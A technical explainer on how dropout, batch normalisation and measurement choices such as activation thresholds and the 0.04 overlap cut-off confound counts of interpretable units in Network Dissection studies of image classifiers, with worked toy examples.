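# Confounds in measuring how training choices change counts of interpretable units

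## How interpretable units are counted

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network in terms people can follow. One approach is to study individual units. A researcher runs many images through the network, records where in the images each unit responds strongly, and checks whether those places match a named concept, such as a lamp or a dog. The researcher can then count the matching units in a layer and use that count to compare networks, such as the same design trained with and without a regulariser. Strictly, a regulariser is a technique that keeps a network from fitting chance patterns in its training data, but in these comparisons the word covers any change to training whose effect on the units researchers want to measure.

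The count comes at the end of a fairly long calculation, and a comparison can go wrong at any point in it.

### Units and activation maps

The best-known counts concern convolutional networks, a standard design for image recognition. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) explains their main component, the convolutional layer. A small grid of weights, the kernel, slides across the input. At each location the layer multiplies every weight by the input value beneath it and adds up the products. A colour image has three input channels (red, green and blue), so the kernel has one slice for each, and the layer sums the three results. A further step usually sets negative values to zero.

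Each kernel produces its own grid of numbers, called an output channel, and each output channel is one unit. The grid a unit produces for a given image is its activation map. The same weights apply at every location, so shifting the image shifts the map, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls equivariance to translation. A high value in the map therefore marks roughly where the unit's pattern appears in the image. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has 256 units in its fifth and last convolutional layer, conv5. Each produces a map of 13 by 13 values, far coarser than the image.

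### Dropout and batch normalisation

Dropout removes units at random during training. In the version that Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues introduced in *Dropout* (2014), each unit stays in the network with a fixed probability p for each training example. At test time, all units are present and their outgoing weights are multiplied by p. Dropout is meant to stop units from co-adapting, so that each one is useful without particular other units to correct its errors.

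*Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced batch normalisation, which shifts and scales each unit's values to mean zero and variance one across all positions of all images in the current mini-batch (the group of examples used in one training step). It then applies a scale and shift learned for each unit. The values for one image therefore depend on the other images in its mini-batch. Ioffe and Szegedy found that this had a regularising effect, strong enough that they could weaken or remove dropout.

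Dropout and batch normalisation add no randomness after training. Dropout is off, and batch normalisation applies a fixed linear function to each unit's value. If two trained networks give different counts, the difference comes from their learned weights or from the counting.

### The Network Dissection procedure

The most cited counts come from a method developed at MIT, which *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou et al., 2017) applied to a range of image networks. The method treats each unit as a crude segmentation program, one that marks which pixels of an image belong to a concept. If the pixels where a unit is most active overlap enough with the pixels labelled "lamp", the unit counts as a lamp detector.

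The labels come from Broden (Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset), which merges several existing collections into 63,305 images, according to Zhou, Bau and colleagues' 2017 conference slides for *Network Dissection*. Its 1,197 concepts fall into six categories (scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours). Most labels mark individual pixels, but scene and texture labels cover whole images.

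The procedure for one layer runs as follows.

1. Run every Broden image x through the network and store the activation map of each unit k.
2. Set the unit's activation threshold T at the level that its activations exceed at 0.5% of positions, taken over all images together. An AlexNet conv5 unit has about 10.7 million positions across Broden, so some 53,500 of them lie above the threshold.
3. Upsample each map to the size of the label mask by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the values between neighbouring map positions in proportion to distance.
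4. Binarise the result. Pixels at or above T form the unit's active region M, and all other pixels count as inactive.
5. Compute the overlap score of the active region with the labelled region L of every concept c.
6. Keep the concept with the highest score as the unit's label.
7. Call the unit a detector if that score exceeds the overlap cut-off of 0.04.
8. Count the different labels among the layer's detectors.

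Step 2 sets a separate threshold for each unit, so multiplying all of a unit's activations by ten also multiplies its threshold by ten and leaves its active region unchanged. This helps when one of the two networks has batch normalisation, which rescales units.

The overlap score in step 5 is intersection over union, or IoU:

$$
\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}
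$$

The numerator is the number of pixels where the unit is active and the concept is present. The denominator is the number of pixels where at least one of these is true. Both numbers are totals across the images, added up before dividing, so each pair of unit and concept gets one score for the entire dataset. With 256 units and 1,197 concepts, AlexNet conv5 has 306,432 scores.

The sums include only images that have at least one label from the same category as c. Some of the collections in Broden have texture labels but no object labels, so without this restriction a lamp unit's score would drop when it responded to lamps that nobody had labelled.

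A score of 0.04 means that of every 100 pixels in at least one of the two regions, four are in both. This is a modest requirement, but scores are generally low. On the *Network Dissection* project page, Bau, Zhou and colleagues show 30 selected units from three networks as examples of good matches, with scores from 0.058 to 0.293.

### One unit worked through

Suppose that images are 4 by 4 pixels and that a unit produces a 2 by 2 map, each map position covering one 2 by 2 block of pixels. For image A the map holds 8 at the top left and 0 in the other three positions. Bilinear upsampling, with pixels at the border taking the nearest value, gives:

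```
8.0   6.0   2.0   0.0
6.0   4.5   1.5   0.0
2.0   1.5   0.5   0.0
0.0   0.0   0.0   0.0
```

For example, the second value in the top row is three quarters of 8 plus one quarter of 0. A real threshold would come from the top 0.5% of positions, but four tiny images have too few positions for that, so this example uses a threshold of 4. The active region is then the block of four pixels at the top left. Suppose a lamp occupies the second and third pixels of the top two rows. Two pixels are then in both the active region and the lamp, and six are in at least one of them.

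Three more images complete the toy dataset. Image B has a lamp that the unit misses. Image C has object labels but no lamp, and the unit is active on three of its pixels. Image D comes from a texture collection and has no object labels.

| Image | Active pixels | Lamp pixels | Both | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 1 | no object labels | left out | left out |
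| Total | | | 2 | 15 |

The overlap score for "lamp" is 2/15, or 0.133. Averaging the three images' separate ratios would give 0.111, so anyone who reimplements the method has to sum the numerators and denominators across the images before dividing.

The unit also has scores for other concepts. Image C contains a chair of eight pixels, one of them active, which gives one shared pixel and a union of ten. The four active pixels of image A raise the union to 14, so the score for "chair" is 1/14, or 0.071. Image D has the texture "striped" across all 16 pixels, one of them active. No other image has texture labels, so the score for "striped" is 1/16, or 0.063. The scores for "lamp", "chair" and "striped" all exceed 0.04, but the unit counts once, as a lamp detector, because step 6 keeps only the best label.

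### Detectors, unique detectors and ratios

Authors sum up a layer in several ways, and readers often confuse them. The number of detectors is the number of units that pass the cut-off. The unique detector count is the number of different concepts among those units' labels. Either figure can also appear as a ratio, divided by the number of units in the layer. A layer with five units and a dataset with three concepts are enough to separate them:

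| Unit | Dog | Tree | Red | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.12** | 0.01 | 0.02 | dog |
| 2 | **0.09** | 0.02 | 0.01 | dog |
| 3 | 0.02 | **0.07** | 0.05 | tree |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | none |
| 5 | **0.06** | 0.01 | 0.03 | dog |

Four units are detectors, and they cover two concepts. The ratios are 4/5 = 0.8 for detectors and 2/5 = 0.4 for unique detectors. Unit 3 passes the cut-off for "red" but matches "tree" better, so "red" does not add to the unique count.

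Suppose someone retrains the same layer with a regulariser and finds one dog unit, one tree unit, one red unit and two unlabelled units. The number of detectors has fallen from four to three, while the unique count has risen from two to three. Both counts are correct, so an author could report that the regulariser made the layer either less or more interpretable, depending on which count they cite.

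Real networks show the same reversal. In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* (2017), Zhou, Bau and Torralba list the object detectors in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and of the much deeper ResNet. They dissected two copies of each network, one trained on ImageNet, a collection of object photographs, and one trained on Places, a collection of scenes. The ratios below are calculated using the layer widths.

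| Network and training data | Units | Detectors | Unique detectors | Detectors / units | Unique / units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 256 | 49 | 21 | 19.1% | 8.2% |
| AlexNet, Places | 256 | 81 | 40 | 31.6% | 15.6% |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 2,048 | 858 | 75 | 41.9% | 3.7% |
| ResNet, Places | 2,048 | 774 | 84 | 37.8% | 4.1% |

ResNet has more detectors when trained on ImageNet, but more unique detectors when trained on Places. The two counts differ because some units share a label. Dogs are the most frequent label in the networks trained on ImageNet, and even for the small AlexNet trained on Places, the slides of Zhou and colleagues show two units, 144 and 200, both labeled "mountain". The choice of count matters even more when comparing architectures. When both are trained on Places, ResNet has about twice as many unique detectors as AlexNet, but only about a quarter as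 many per unit.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) report both the unique count and its ratio to the number of units in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the longer journal account of the method. ResNet has the highest count, and VGG has the highest ratio. They choose the unique count because it better reflects the diversity of concepts in a layer, but acknowledge that it might favour large networks. Most regulariser comparisons avoid this problem because both models have the same number of units, so dividing by it cannot change their order, but researchers still have to choose between counting all detectors and counting unique detectors.

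None of these figures counts the units that people find interpretable, because a unit can make sense to a person and still get a poor label or no label at all. Bau and colleagues checked their labels with human raters on AlexNet trained on scenes. In conv5, raters accepted a description written by a person for 194 of the 256 units. For those 194 units, they judged 71% of the automatic labels descriptive, compared with 91% of the human descriptions in a second round of rating. In the first layer, where Broden has few suitable concepts, they judged only 37% of the automatic labels descriptive.

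### What a confound is

In a comparison of this kind, a confound is anything other than the regulariser's effect on the units that changes the count. Some confounds enter during training. When Ioffe and Szegedy built the faster versions of their batch-normalised network, they raised the learning rate at least fivefold, removed dropout, cut the penalty on large weights by a factor of five and distorted the training images less. If dissection found different counts in one of those networks and the original, the difference would have at least five possible causes. A clean comparison would need the version they trained with batch normalisation as the only change.

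Other confounds come from the measurement. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) revised the procedure in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. They set the activation threshold at the top 1%, replaced the human labels with the output of a segmentation model, and scored 1,825 concepts, but kept 4% as the cut-off for the matches they list. In the last convolutional layer of a VGG network trained on scenes, they found units for 93 concepts, made up of 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. That total cannot be compared with a count from 2017, because the two procedures would give different counts even for the same network.

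The count of interpretable units depends on the training run and its random seed, the layer, the images, the concepts, and the source of the concept labels. It also depends on the activation threshold, the upsampling method, the overlap score and its cut-off, the rule that each unit keeps one label, how the results are summarized, and the decision to score single units rather than weighted combinations of them.

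## What experiments on dropout and batch normalisation reported

### The AlexNet experiment of 2017

In a short subsection of *Network Dissection* on regularisers, Bau and colleagues trained six versions of AlexNet on Places205, which has 2.4 million images in 205 scene categories, and dissected conv5 in each. The baseline trained for 300,000 iterations of 256 images and had dropout in its fully connected layers, which come after conv5. Three repeats started from different random weights. One variant had no dropout, and another had batch normalisation at every convolutional layer. The variants' accuracies were all between 49.2% and 50.5%.

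The repeats had similar numbers of detectors and of unique detectors. The network without dropout had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Bau and colleagues write that batch normalisation "seems to decrease interpretability significantly", though they report no statistical test.

Bau and colleagues also did not print the values. They drew the counts as stacked bars, on axes that run to 200 detectors and 100 unique detectors, so any percentage quoted for the drop is either an estimate from the bars or a new count. Their project page lists dissection results for all of these networks and for a fourth repeat that the paper leaves out.

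In the longer journal account, Zhou, Bau and colleagues describe the same variants, accuracies and three findings. The two publications report one experiment, with one network for each regulariser change. The baseline and its repeats show roughly how much the count varies by chance in an ordinary AlexNet. There are no such repeats for the network without dropout or the one with batch normalisation.

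The dropout finding is about the mix of concepts, and Bau and colleagues do not state whether the total number of detectors rose or fell. The mix can change while the total stays the same. Suppose the baseline has 60 object units and 20 texture units, and the network without dropout has 44 and 36. Both networks have 80 detectors, but an author who counts only object units would report a fall of 27%.

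The mix also affects how far to trust the labels. Zhou, Bau and colleagues report that, for conv5 of a scene-trained AlexNet, human raters accepted 75% of the automatic labels for object units but only 39% for texture units. At those rates, about 53 units in the invented baseline would have labels that raters would accept, compared with about 47 in the network without dropout, although the raw count is 80 in both.

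### Dropout on the measured layer

The 2017 experiment applied dropout only to layers after conv5, so it affected conv5 only through the error signal passed back during training. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, applied dropout to conv5 itself. Their baseline was an AlexNet trained on Places with 365 scene categories, and it already had dropout in the fully connected layers fc6 and fc7. They added channel dropout, which set half of conv5's activation maps to zero at random in each training batch. Accuracy was 2% lower than the baseline's.

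Dissecting the resulting network showed that its conv5 layer had far fewer interpretable units than the baseline's. As in 2017, the evidence is a chart, and the text gives no totals.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues also measured how much the network depended on each unit. They ablated (disabled) one unit at a time in the trained network and recorded how much accuracy each scene category lost. A unit's largest class-accuracy drop is the loss in the category that lost most. Large losses in a few categories barely change overall accuracy, which is averaged over 365 categories. Ablating a conv5 unit that responds to beds lowered accuracy by 23 points for "youth hostel" and 15 for "bedroom", but overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%. Those two losses together account for about 0.1 of a point of the overall drop.

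Sorting a layer's units by their largest drop gives a curve. In the baseline's conv5, the curve peaks at 50 points, and more than half of the units are above 10. Channel dropout lowered and flattened the curve for conv5 and raised it for conv4, the layer below. Zhou, Sun and colleagues conclude that the class information in conv5 had spread across units, and they interpret the rise in conv4 as compensation.

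Training would spread a signal across several units because the signal is then more likely to survive channel dropout. If only one unit signals beds, dropout removes the signal half of the time, but with five such units, all five are missing in only about 3% of batches (0.5 to the fifth power).

The flatter curve is weak evidence about interpretability, however. A network trained with half of its conv5 units missing should be little affected by the loss of one, whatever the units respond to. Five identical bed detectors would produce a flat curve, and all five would still be easy to interpret. The dissection result is more informative, because exact copies would have kept the number of detectors high, and it fell. That is consistent with single units matching concepts less well. Ablation damage rose in conv4, which is a reason to measure more than one layer. But Zhou, Sun and colleagues show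 dissection results only for conv5, so conv4 may or may not have gained detectors.

Put side by side, the two experiments seem to disagree about dropout:

| | Bau and colleagues | Zhou, Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network with less dropout | none | fc6 and fc7 |
| Network with more dropout | fully connected layers | fc6, fc7 and half of conv5's channels |
| Effect of more dropout on conv5 | more object detectors, fewer texture detectors | far fewer interpretable units |

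The 2017 experiment compared a network without dropout to one with dropout in later layers. The 2018 experiment compared a network with that same kind of dropout to one with more. The results can both be true, and neither shows that dropout in general makes units more or less interpretable. Claims about dropout need to include the layer with the dropout, the layer measured and the fraction of units removed.

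### Batch normalisation and class selectivity

Zhou, Sun and colleagues also trained an AlexNet with batch normalisation on all five convolutional layers, and its accuracy was similar to the baseline's. The largest class-accuracy drops were smaller than the baseline's in every convolutional layer, so each unit carried less information specific to one class. This result agrees in direction with the 2017 count, but it is not a second count of interpretable units, because the dissection chart covers only the baseline and the network with channel dropout.

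Similar evidence had come from a different kind of network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, trained 11-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, four with batch normalisation and four without. For each unit they computed class selectivity:

$$
\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}
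$$

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activity for the class that excites it most, and μ_−max is its mean activity over all the other classes. A unit scores 1 if it is active for only one class and 0 if it is equally active for all classes.

A large fraction of the units had high selectivity in networks trained without batch normalisation. Selectivity was substantially lower with batch normalisation, but the mutual information between a unit's activity and the image's class, which measures how much the activity reveals about the class, was higher. These results are compatible because a unit that responds to several classes can be less selective but more informative. With ten equally common classes, a unit that is fully active for one class and silent for the rest has a selectivity of 1 and provides 0.47 bits of information, while a unit that is fully active for five classes and silent for the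 rest has a selectivity of only 0.38 but provides 1 bit. Morcos and colleagues conclude that batch normalisation encourages units with information about several classes.

How much does this say about a count of concept detectors? Less than it may seem, for two reasons.

A unit can respond to a concept without being selective for a class. For example, a unit that responds to lamps can be active in bedrooms, living rooms and hotel lobbies, so it has low selectivity for any one scene class but could still have a high overlap score with "lamp". Morcos and colleagues note that they did not examine selectivity for features other than classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that a unit's best overlap score predicted its largest class-accuracy drop less strongly than class selectivity did. They suggest that units aligned with a concept contribute to many classes.

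Class selectivity also depends on a unit's resting level. If a unit's mean activity is 9 for its best class and 1 for the others, its selectivity is 0.8. Adding 4 to all its values raises the means to 13 and 5 and lowers selectivity to 0.44, although the unit separates the classes as well as before. Batch normalisation includes a learned shift, so some of the difference in selectivity could come from such shifts. They don't affect the overlap score, because the activation threshold moves by the same amount.

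Morcos and colleagues also ablated growing sets of units in random order. Networks with batch normalisation kept their accuracy for longer than those without it. To test dropout, they trained small fully connected networks on handwritten digits, dropping 10%, 20% or 30% of units. These networks lost little accuracy until the ablated fraction passed the fraction dropped in training. Beyond that point, networks that had memorised random labels failed much sooner than those that had learned real ones. They had predicted such a limit, since a network can withstand dropout with just enough copies of the information it needs.

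The ablation methods differ between the two studies. Morcos and colleagues set a unit's activity to zero, while Zhou, Sun and colleagues describe setting its weight and bias to zero. When batch normalisation follows the convolution, a unit with zero weight and bias still has a constant value that depends on the stored mean and the learned scale and shift. That constant can be above zero, so it is safer to zero the activity after normalisation.

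Later work has mostly taken up another claim by Morcos and colleagues, that highly selective units matter no more to a network's accuracy than others. Zhou, Sun and colleagues confirmed this for overall accuracy but found that selective units matter a good deal to particular classes. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reviews further tests. Kanda and colleagues replicated the finding that selectivity is not associated with better generalisation. Another group confirmed the results for single units, but selectivity appeared to be beneficial when it ablated units cumulatively. The review adds that ablation can show only whether a trained network uses selective units, not whether it needed to learn them. Whether batch normalisation reduces the number of selective units is a separate question, and the evidence here on it is still the four pairs of CIFAR-10 networks and the AlexNet curves.

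### Scores without a concept dataset

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, measured interpretability without labelled concepts or a cut-off. For each unit in a network's penultimate layer, they collected the 50 images that activated it most. They cropped these images around the relevant region and passed the crops through DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model that turns each image into a vector. Similar images get vectors that point in similar directions, so they measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors and used it to compute three scores.

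- Clarity is the average similarity between all pairs of a unit's images. If a unit had three images with pairwise similarities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, its clarity would be 0.5.
- Polysemanticity measures how far a unit's images fall into unlike groups. A clustering method splits them into two groups, and the score is one minus the similarity of the groups. Groups with a similarity of 0.2 give 0.8.
- Redundancy compares units with each other. Each unit gets its similarity to the unit most like it, and the layer's score is the average. If units A and B have a similarity of 0.9, A and C 0.3, and B and C 0.4, the score is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4)/3, or 0.73.

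In user studies, clarity, polysemanticity and the similarity measure each correlated with people's judgements at 0.74 or more.

Dreyer and colleagues trained four kinds of network for 100 epochs on a few dozen ImageNet classes, with and without 40% dropout. Two were VGG-13 networks, one plain and one with batch normalisation. The scores below are percentages, first without dropout and then with it.

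| Network | Clarity | Polysemanticity | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 45.0 → 44.0 | 91.9 → 92.3 | 84.3 → 83.4 |
| ResNet50 | 47.1 → 47.9 | 89.6 → 89.9 | 88.9 → 89.6 |
| VGG-13 | 41.8 → 47.1 | 83.3 → 83.7 | 81.6 → 85.1 |
| VGG-13 with batch normalisation | 35.5 → 39.6 | 84.7 → 78.4 | 79.1 → 81.6 |

Dropout made the units of both VGG networks clearer and more redundant, and hardly changed the ResNets. Dreyer and colleagues compared eight runs of each kind and found that dropout raised clarity by 5.3 and 4.1 in the VGG networks and by 0.8 in ResNet50. They report a ResNet50 clarity of 47.1 in this comparison, but 47.7 for what looks like the same set-up in their sparsity experiments, with the penalty at zero. The ResNet50 gain from dropout is barely larger than that difference of 0.6, while the VGG gains are well beyond it.

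The table also allows a comparison of VGG-13 with and without batch normalisation, although that was not its purpose. Without dropout, clarity is 41.8 without batch normalisation and 35.5 with it. With dropout, the figures are 47.1 and 39.6. Clarity is lower with batch normalisation in both cases, which agrees in direction with the 2017 count, in a different architecture and on different data. The effect on polysemanticity is less consistent, as batch normalisation raises it slightly without dropout and lowers it by 5.3 points with dropout.

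The studies disagree about the effect of dropout. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that channel dropout spread class information across conv5. Dreyer and colleagues report that dropout made VGG-13's units more specific to single classes. In one of their examples, a unit in the network without dropout responded to both sunsets and feathers, while its closest match in the network with dropout responded only to flamingo feathers.

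Differences in set-up could account for this. The VGG-13 layer has more than 500 units for a few dozen classes, enough to keep several specialised units for each class. AlexNet's conv5 has only 256 units for 365 categories, which favours sharing units between categories over duplicating them. Nobody has tested that explanation in these experiments. The experiments may also have applied dropout to different layers, as Dreyer and colleagues describe setting 40% of neurons to zero without naming the layers.

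The scores can also move in opposite directions. Suppose four units respond to four different animals, each with a clarity of 0.5, and after retraining all four respond to flamingos, with a clarity of 0.6. Clarity has risen, but the unique detector count has fallen from four to one. Redundancy rose in the VGG networks, so some of this could be happening there.

Clarity is also based on only 50 images per unit, whereas about 53,500 positions exceed an activation threshold in AlexNet conv5. A unit can look consistent at its highest activations but respond to a mixture of things at lower ones. For example, when Zhou, Bau and colleagues randomly mixed the units of conv5, one mixture appeared to be a good head detector in its top images, but its overlap score over the whole dataset was lower than that of the original head unit.

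### The whitening conjecture

Bau and colleagues offered an intuition for the fall under batch normalisation but did not test it. They suggested that batch normalisation "whitens" each layer's activations, which smooths out differences of scale and lets the network rotate its axes easily during training. Concepts would then be spread over mixtures of units, much as they are after a random rotation. In conv5, a random rotation cut the number of unique detectors by 80%.

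The word "whitens" is too strong. Whitening a layer gives every unit a variance of one and removes all correlation between units. Batch normalisation treats each unit separately, so it does only the first of these. Take two units with variances of 4 and 9 and a covariance of 4.8, which is a correlation of 0.8. Batch normalisation divides the first by 2 and the second by 3:

$$
\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 4.8 \\ 4.8 & 9 \end{pmatrix}
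\;\rightarrow\;
\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}
$$

The variances are now equal, but the correlation is still 0.8. Full whitening would have put zeros in its place.

In a fully whitened layer, any rotation of the axes gives units that are still uncorrelated with variance one, so the variances and correlations do not single out any set of axes. In the batch-normalised pair, a rotation by 45 degrees gives units with variances of 1.8 and 0.2. Batch normalisation would shrink the first and stretch the second, which changes the representation. The usual next step, setting negative values to zero, also acts on each unit separately, so its effect depends on the choice of axes. Batch normalisation therefore does not leave the axes free to rotate in the way the conjecture suggests, though it could still make some rotations easier for training to reach.

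A second possibility is that batch normalisation changes the count directly, by rescaling the units that dissection then measures. Rescaling alone cannot do this, since each unit's threshold scales with its activations, and adding a shift makes no difference. Suppose every value a of a unit becomes sa + t, with s positive. The threshold T becomes sT + t. Bilinear upsampling keeps the same relation, because its weights at each pixel add up to one. For the upsampled value S at any pixel,

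$$
sS + t \ge sT + t \quad \text{exactly when} \quad S \ge T
$$

so the active region stays the same. In the earlier toy example, the lamp unit's threshold was 4 and its four active pixels had values of 8, 6, 6 and 4.5. Halve everything and add 1. The threshold becomes 3, the four pixels become 5, 4, 4 and 3.25, and every other pixel is at 2 or below. The same four pixels are active, and all the overlap scores are as before.

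The proof does not cover a negative scale, which would turn the unit's lowest values into its highest. It also may not hold if the shift comes before the step that sets negative values to zero, because the shift then changes which values that step removes and can alter the upsampled map at the edges of an active region. Neither limit affects a check on a finished network, where batch normalisation is linear and fixed. An engineer can fold it into the weights of the convolution before it and delete the normalisation step. The network still computes the same activations, so dissection gives the same count.

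Any effect on the count must therefore arise during training, through the learned weights. Training with batch normalisation may mix the units, as a rotation would. It also speeds up training, so the two networks may be at different stages after 300,000 iterations. The 2017 experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. The rotation explanation could be tested by applying a random rotation to the units of the network trained with batch normalisation. If training had already mixed them as thoroughly as a random rotation does, the count should hardly fall.

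Other results in the journal account by Zhou, Bau and colleagues show that batch normalisation does not prevent a high count. They rank ResNet first by unique detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Only the first two include batch normalisation as standard. Dreyer and colleagues report a similar pattern in their scores, with ResNets clearer than the plain VGG-13 when none of the networks has dropout.

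This does not rule out that batch normalisation lowers the count, because ResNet and DenseNet differ from the others in much else, including depth and the connections between layers. Width can also make a large difference. Zhou, Bau and colleagues tripled AlexNet's conv5 from 256 to 768 units and replaced the fully connected layers with an average over each map. Accuracy changed by about half a point, and the number of unique detectors rose considerably. This comparison does not isolate width, however, because the fully connected layers they removed were the ones that had dropout.

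## Setting the activation threshold and the overlap cut-off

The comparisons of dropout and batch normalisation in AlexNet use an activation threshold at the top 0.5% of positions and an overlap cut-off of 0.04, both chosen by the experimenters. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026) note in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* that 0.5% is still the common setting. Neither number follows from a theory of what a detector is, and a regulariser can change a count by moving units across either one.

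### The highest score a concept can reach

Let m be the fraction of pixels where a unit is active, and c the fraction that a concept covers. The two regions cannot share more pixels than the smaller one has, and together they cover at least as many as the larger one. Therefore

$$
\mathrm{IoU} \le \frac{\min(m,c)}{\max(m,c)}
$$

If m = 0.005 and a concept covers 20% of pixels, the highest possible score is 0.005/0.2 = 0.025, so even a unit that is active only on that concept fails the cut-off. The highest possible score falls to the cut-off of 0.04 at c = 0.125, so no concept that covers 12.5% of pixels or more can have a detector.

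Very rare concepts have the same problem. If c is below 0.0002, the concept's overlap with a unit can't reach 0.04, even if the unit is active everywhere the concept appears. In a category with 20,000 labelled images, 0.0002 is the area of four images, so a concept that fills a fifth of each image containing it needs more than 20 images to reach the cut-off. Zhou and colleagues include concepts with as few as ten images.

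These limits assume that m is 0.5% in the images used for the score, but it can differ because the score uses only images with labels from the concept's category. If a unit is active on 0.5% of all pixels but on 2% of the pixels in texture images, the upper limit for textures rises from 12.5% to 50%. If it is active on only 0.1% of the pixels in texture images, the limit falls to 2.5%.

Upsampling can also change m, because the threshold is computed from positions in the map and the score from pixels. A position with twice the threshold value and zeros all around it produces an active region that, after upsampling, covers only about 61% of that position's area. A regulariser that scatters a unit's activity over separate positions can therefore shrink its active region slightly, even though both networks use the same threshold rule.

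### What a score of 0.04 requires

The overlap needed for a given score s follows from the definition. If the shared fraction of pixels is I, then s = I/(m + c − I), which gives

$$
I = \frac{s\,(m+c)}{1+s}
$$

For m = 0.005, c = 0.02 and s = 0.04, the shared fraction is 0.00096. A lamp detector that just passes therefore has 19% of its active area on lamps and covers about 5% of the lamp pixels.

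The score is still well above chance. If the unit's activity were unrelated to lamps, only 2% of its active area would lie on lamps. The two regions would share a fraction mc of the pixels, and the score would be about 0.004. The next table repeats the calculation for other concept sizes, with m fixed at 0.005.

| Pixels the concept covers | Highest possible score | Score by chance | Active area on the concept at 0.04 | Part of the concept found at 0.04 |
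|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.0008 | 4.6% | 23% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.0025 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 0.0040 | 19% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.0046 | 42% | 4.2% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.0048 | 81% | 4.0% |

The same cut-off is lenient for small concepts and strict for large ones. A unit can pass with less than 5% of its active area on a concept of the smallest size in the table, but it needs 81% for a concept of the largest size.

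In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), the philosopher Timo Freiesleben calls the 0.04 cut-off "surprisingly low", finds no explanation for it, and points out that even the best example units reach only about 0.30. The ceiling accounts for some of this. With m at 0.5%, a score of 0.30 is possible only for concepts that cover between 0.15% and 1.7% of pixels, so many good matches must score lower. Freiesleben also writes that only a small fraction of ResNet's units exceed 0.04, but the object detectors that Zhou, Bau and Torralba list make up about 40% of its last convolutional layer. The complaint about the missing explanation is fair, because there is no arithmetical reason to prefer 0.04 to 0.03 or 0.06.

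### Two checks on the overlap score

A separate worry is whether intersection over union is a sensible score. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 ways of scoring how well a description fits a unit. They started from a concept that fits and altered its labels. The missing labels test deleted each label with probability one half, to simulate a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test added labels at random until there were twice as many, to simulate one that is too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests.

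The lamp detector at the cut-off illustrates the reasoning:

| Lamp labels | Overlap score | Active area on the concept | Part of the concept found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.040 | 19% | 4.8% |
| Half deleted | 0.033 | 9.6% | 4.8% |
| Doubled at random | 0.024 | 21% | 2.6% |

Removing half the labels does not change the fraction of the concept that the unit detects. Adding random labels slightly raises the share of the unit's active area that falls on the concept. Of the three measures, only the overlap score falls in both cases.

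Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on units from vision and language models. A score passed if it fell noticeably for more than 90% of units in each test, both in the experiments and for idealised units that match a concept perfectly. The overlap score passed, and in the experiments it fell for 93.6% of units with missing labels and 99.8% with extra labels. Two other scores failed. The share of a unit's active area that lies on the concept fell for 98.7% of units with missing labels but 0% with extra labels. The share of the concept that the unit covers fell for 45.7% with missing labels and 99.8% with extra labels. (They call these two scores recall and precision, respectively, because they treat the description as a prediction of the unit's activity.) Four more scores passed, including the plain correlation between a unit's activations and the labels.

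Oikarinen and colleagues regard these tests as a minimum requirement. They also compared the scores on units whose correct concept they knew, such as the output units of classifiers. On a scale where 1 means every correct description outscored every wrong one, correlation averaged 0.88 and the overlap score 0.81. They suspect that splitting activations into active and inactive loses information, and that one threshold rarely suits every unit. Their results support using the overlap score to rank descriptions, but the researchers did not test whether 0.5% and 0.04 are good settings.

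### Moving the activation threshold

Zhou and colleagues varied the activation threshold for AlexNet conv5 from the top 0.25% of positions to the top 4%. Below 0.5% they found fewer objects, because a very small active region misses some of them. Above 0.5%, more units got labels for general things such as colours and textures. A unit that responds to paintings and one that responds to horses were both labelled as detectors of "brown" at loose thresholds.

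Part of this shift is arithmetic. Broden gives every pixel one of eleven colour names, so an average colour covers about 9% of pixels. A unit active on 0.5% of pixels must have 74% of its active area on such a colour to pass the cut-off. The requirement falls to 39% at the top 1%, the setting Bau, Zhu and colleagues adopted in 2020, and to 13% at the top 4%, where chance would give 9%. A unit active on 10% of pixels scores 0.05 for an average colour by chance, so it passes even if it doesn't respond to colour.

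An invented painting unit shows how a label can flip. Suppose paintings cover 1% of pixels and brown covers 9%.

| Active pixels | Active area on paintings | Active area on brown | Score for "painting" | Score for "brown" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 40% | 60% | 0.154 | 0.033 | painting |
| 4% | 10% | 35% | 0.087 | 0.121 | brown |

Loosening the threshold lowers the share of the active region that is brown, but the score for "brown" nearly quadruples because the region is now large enough to overlap with a concept of that size.

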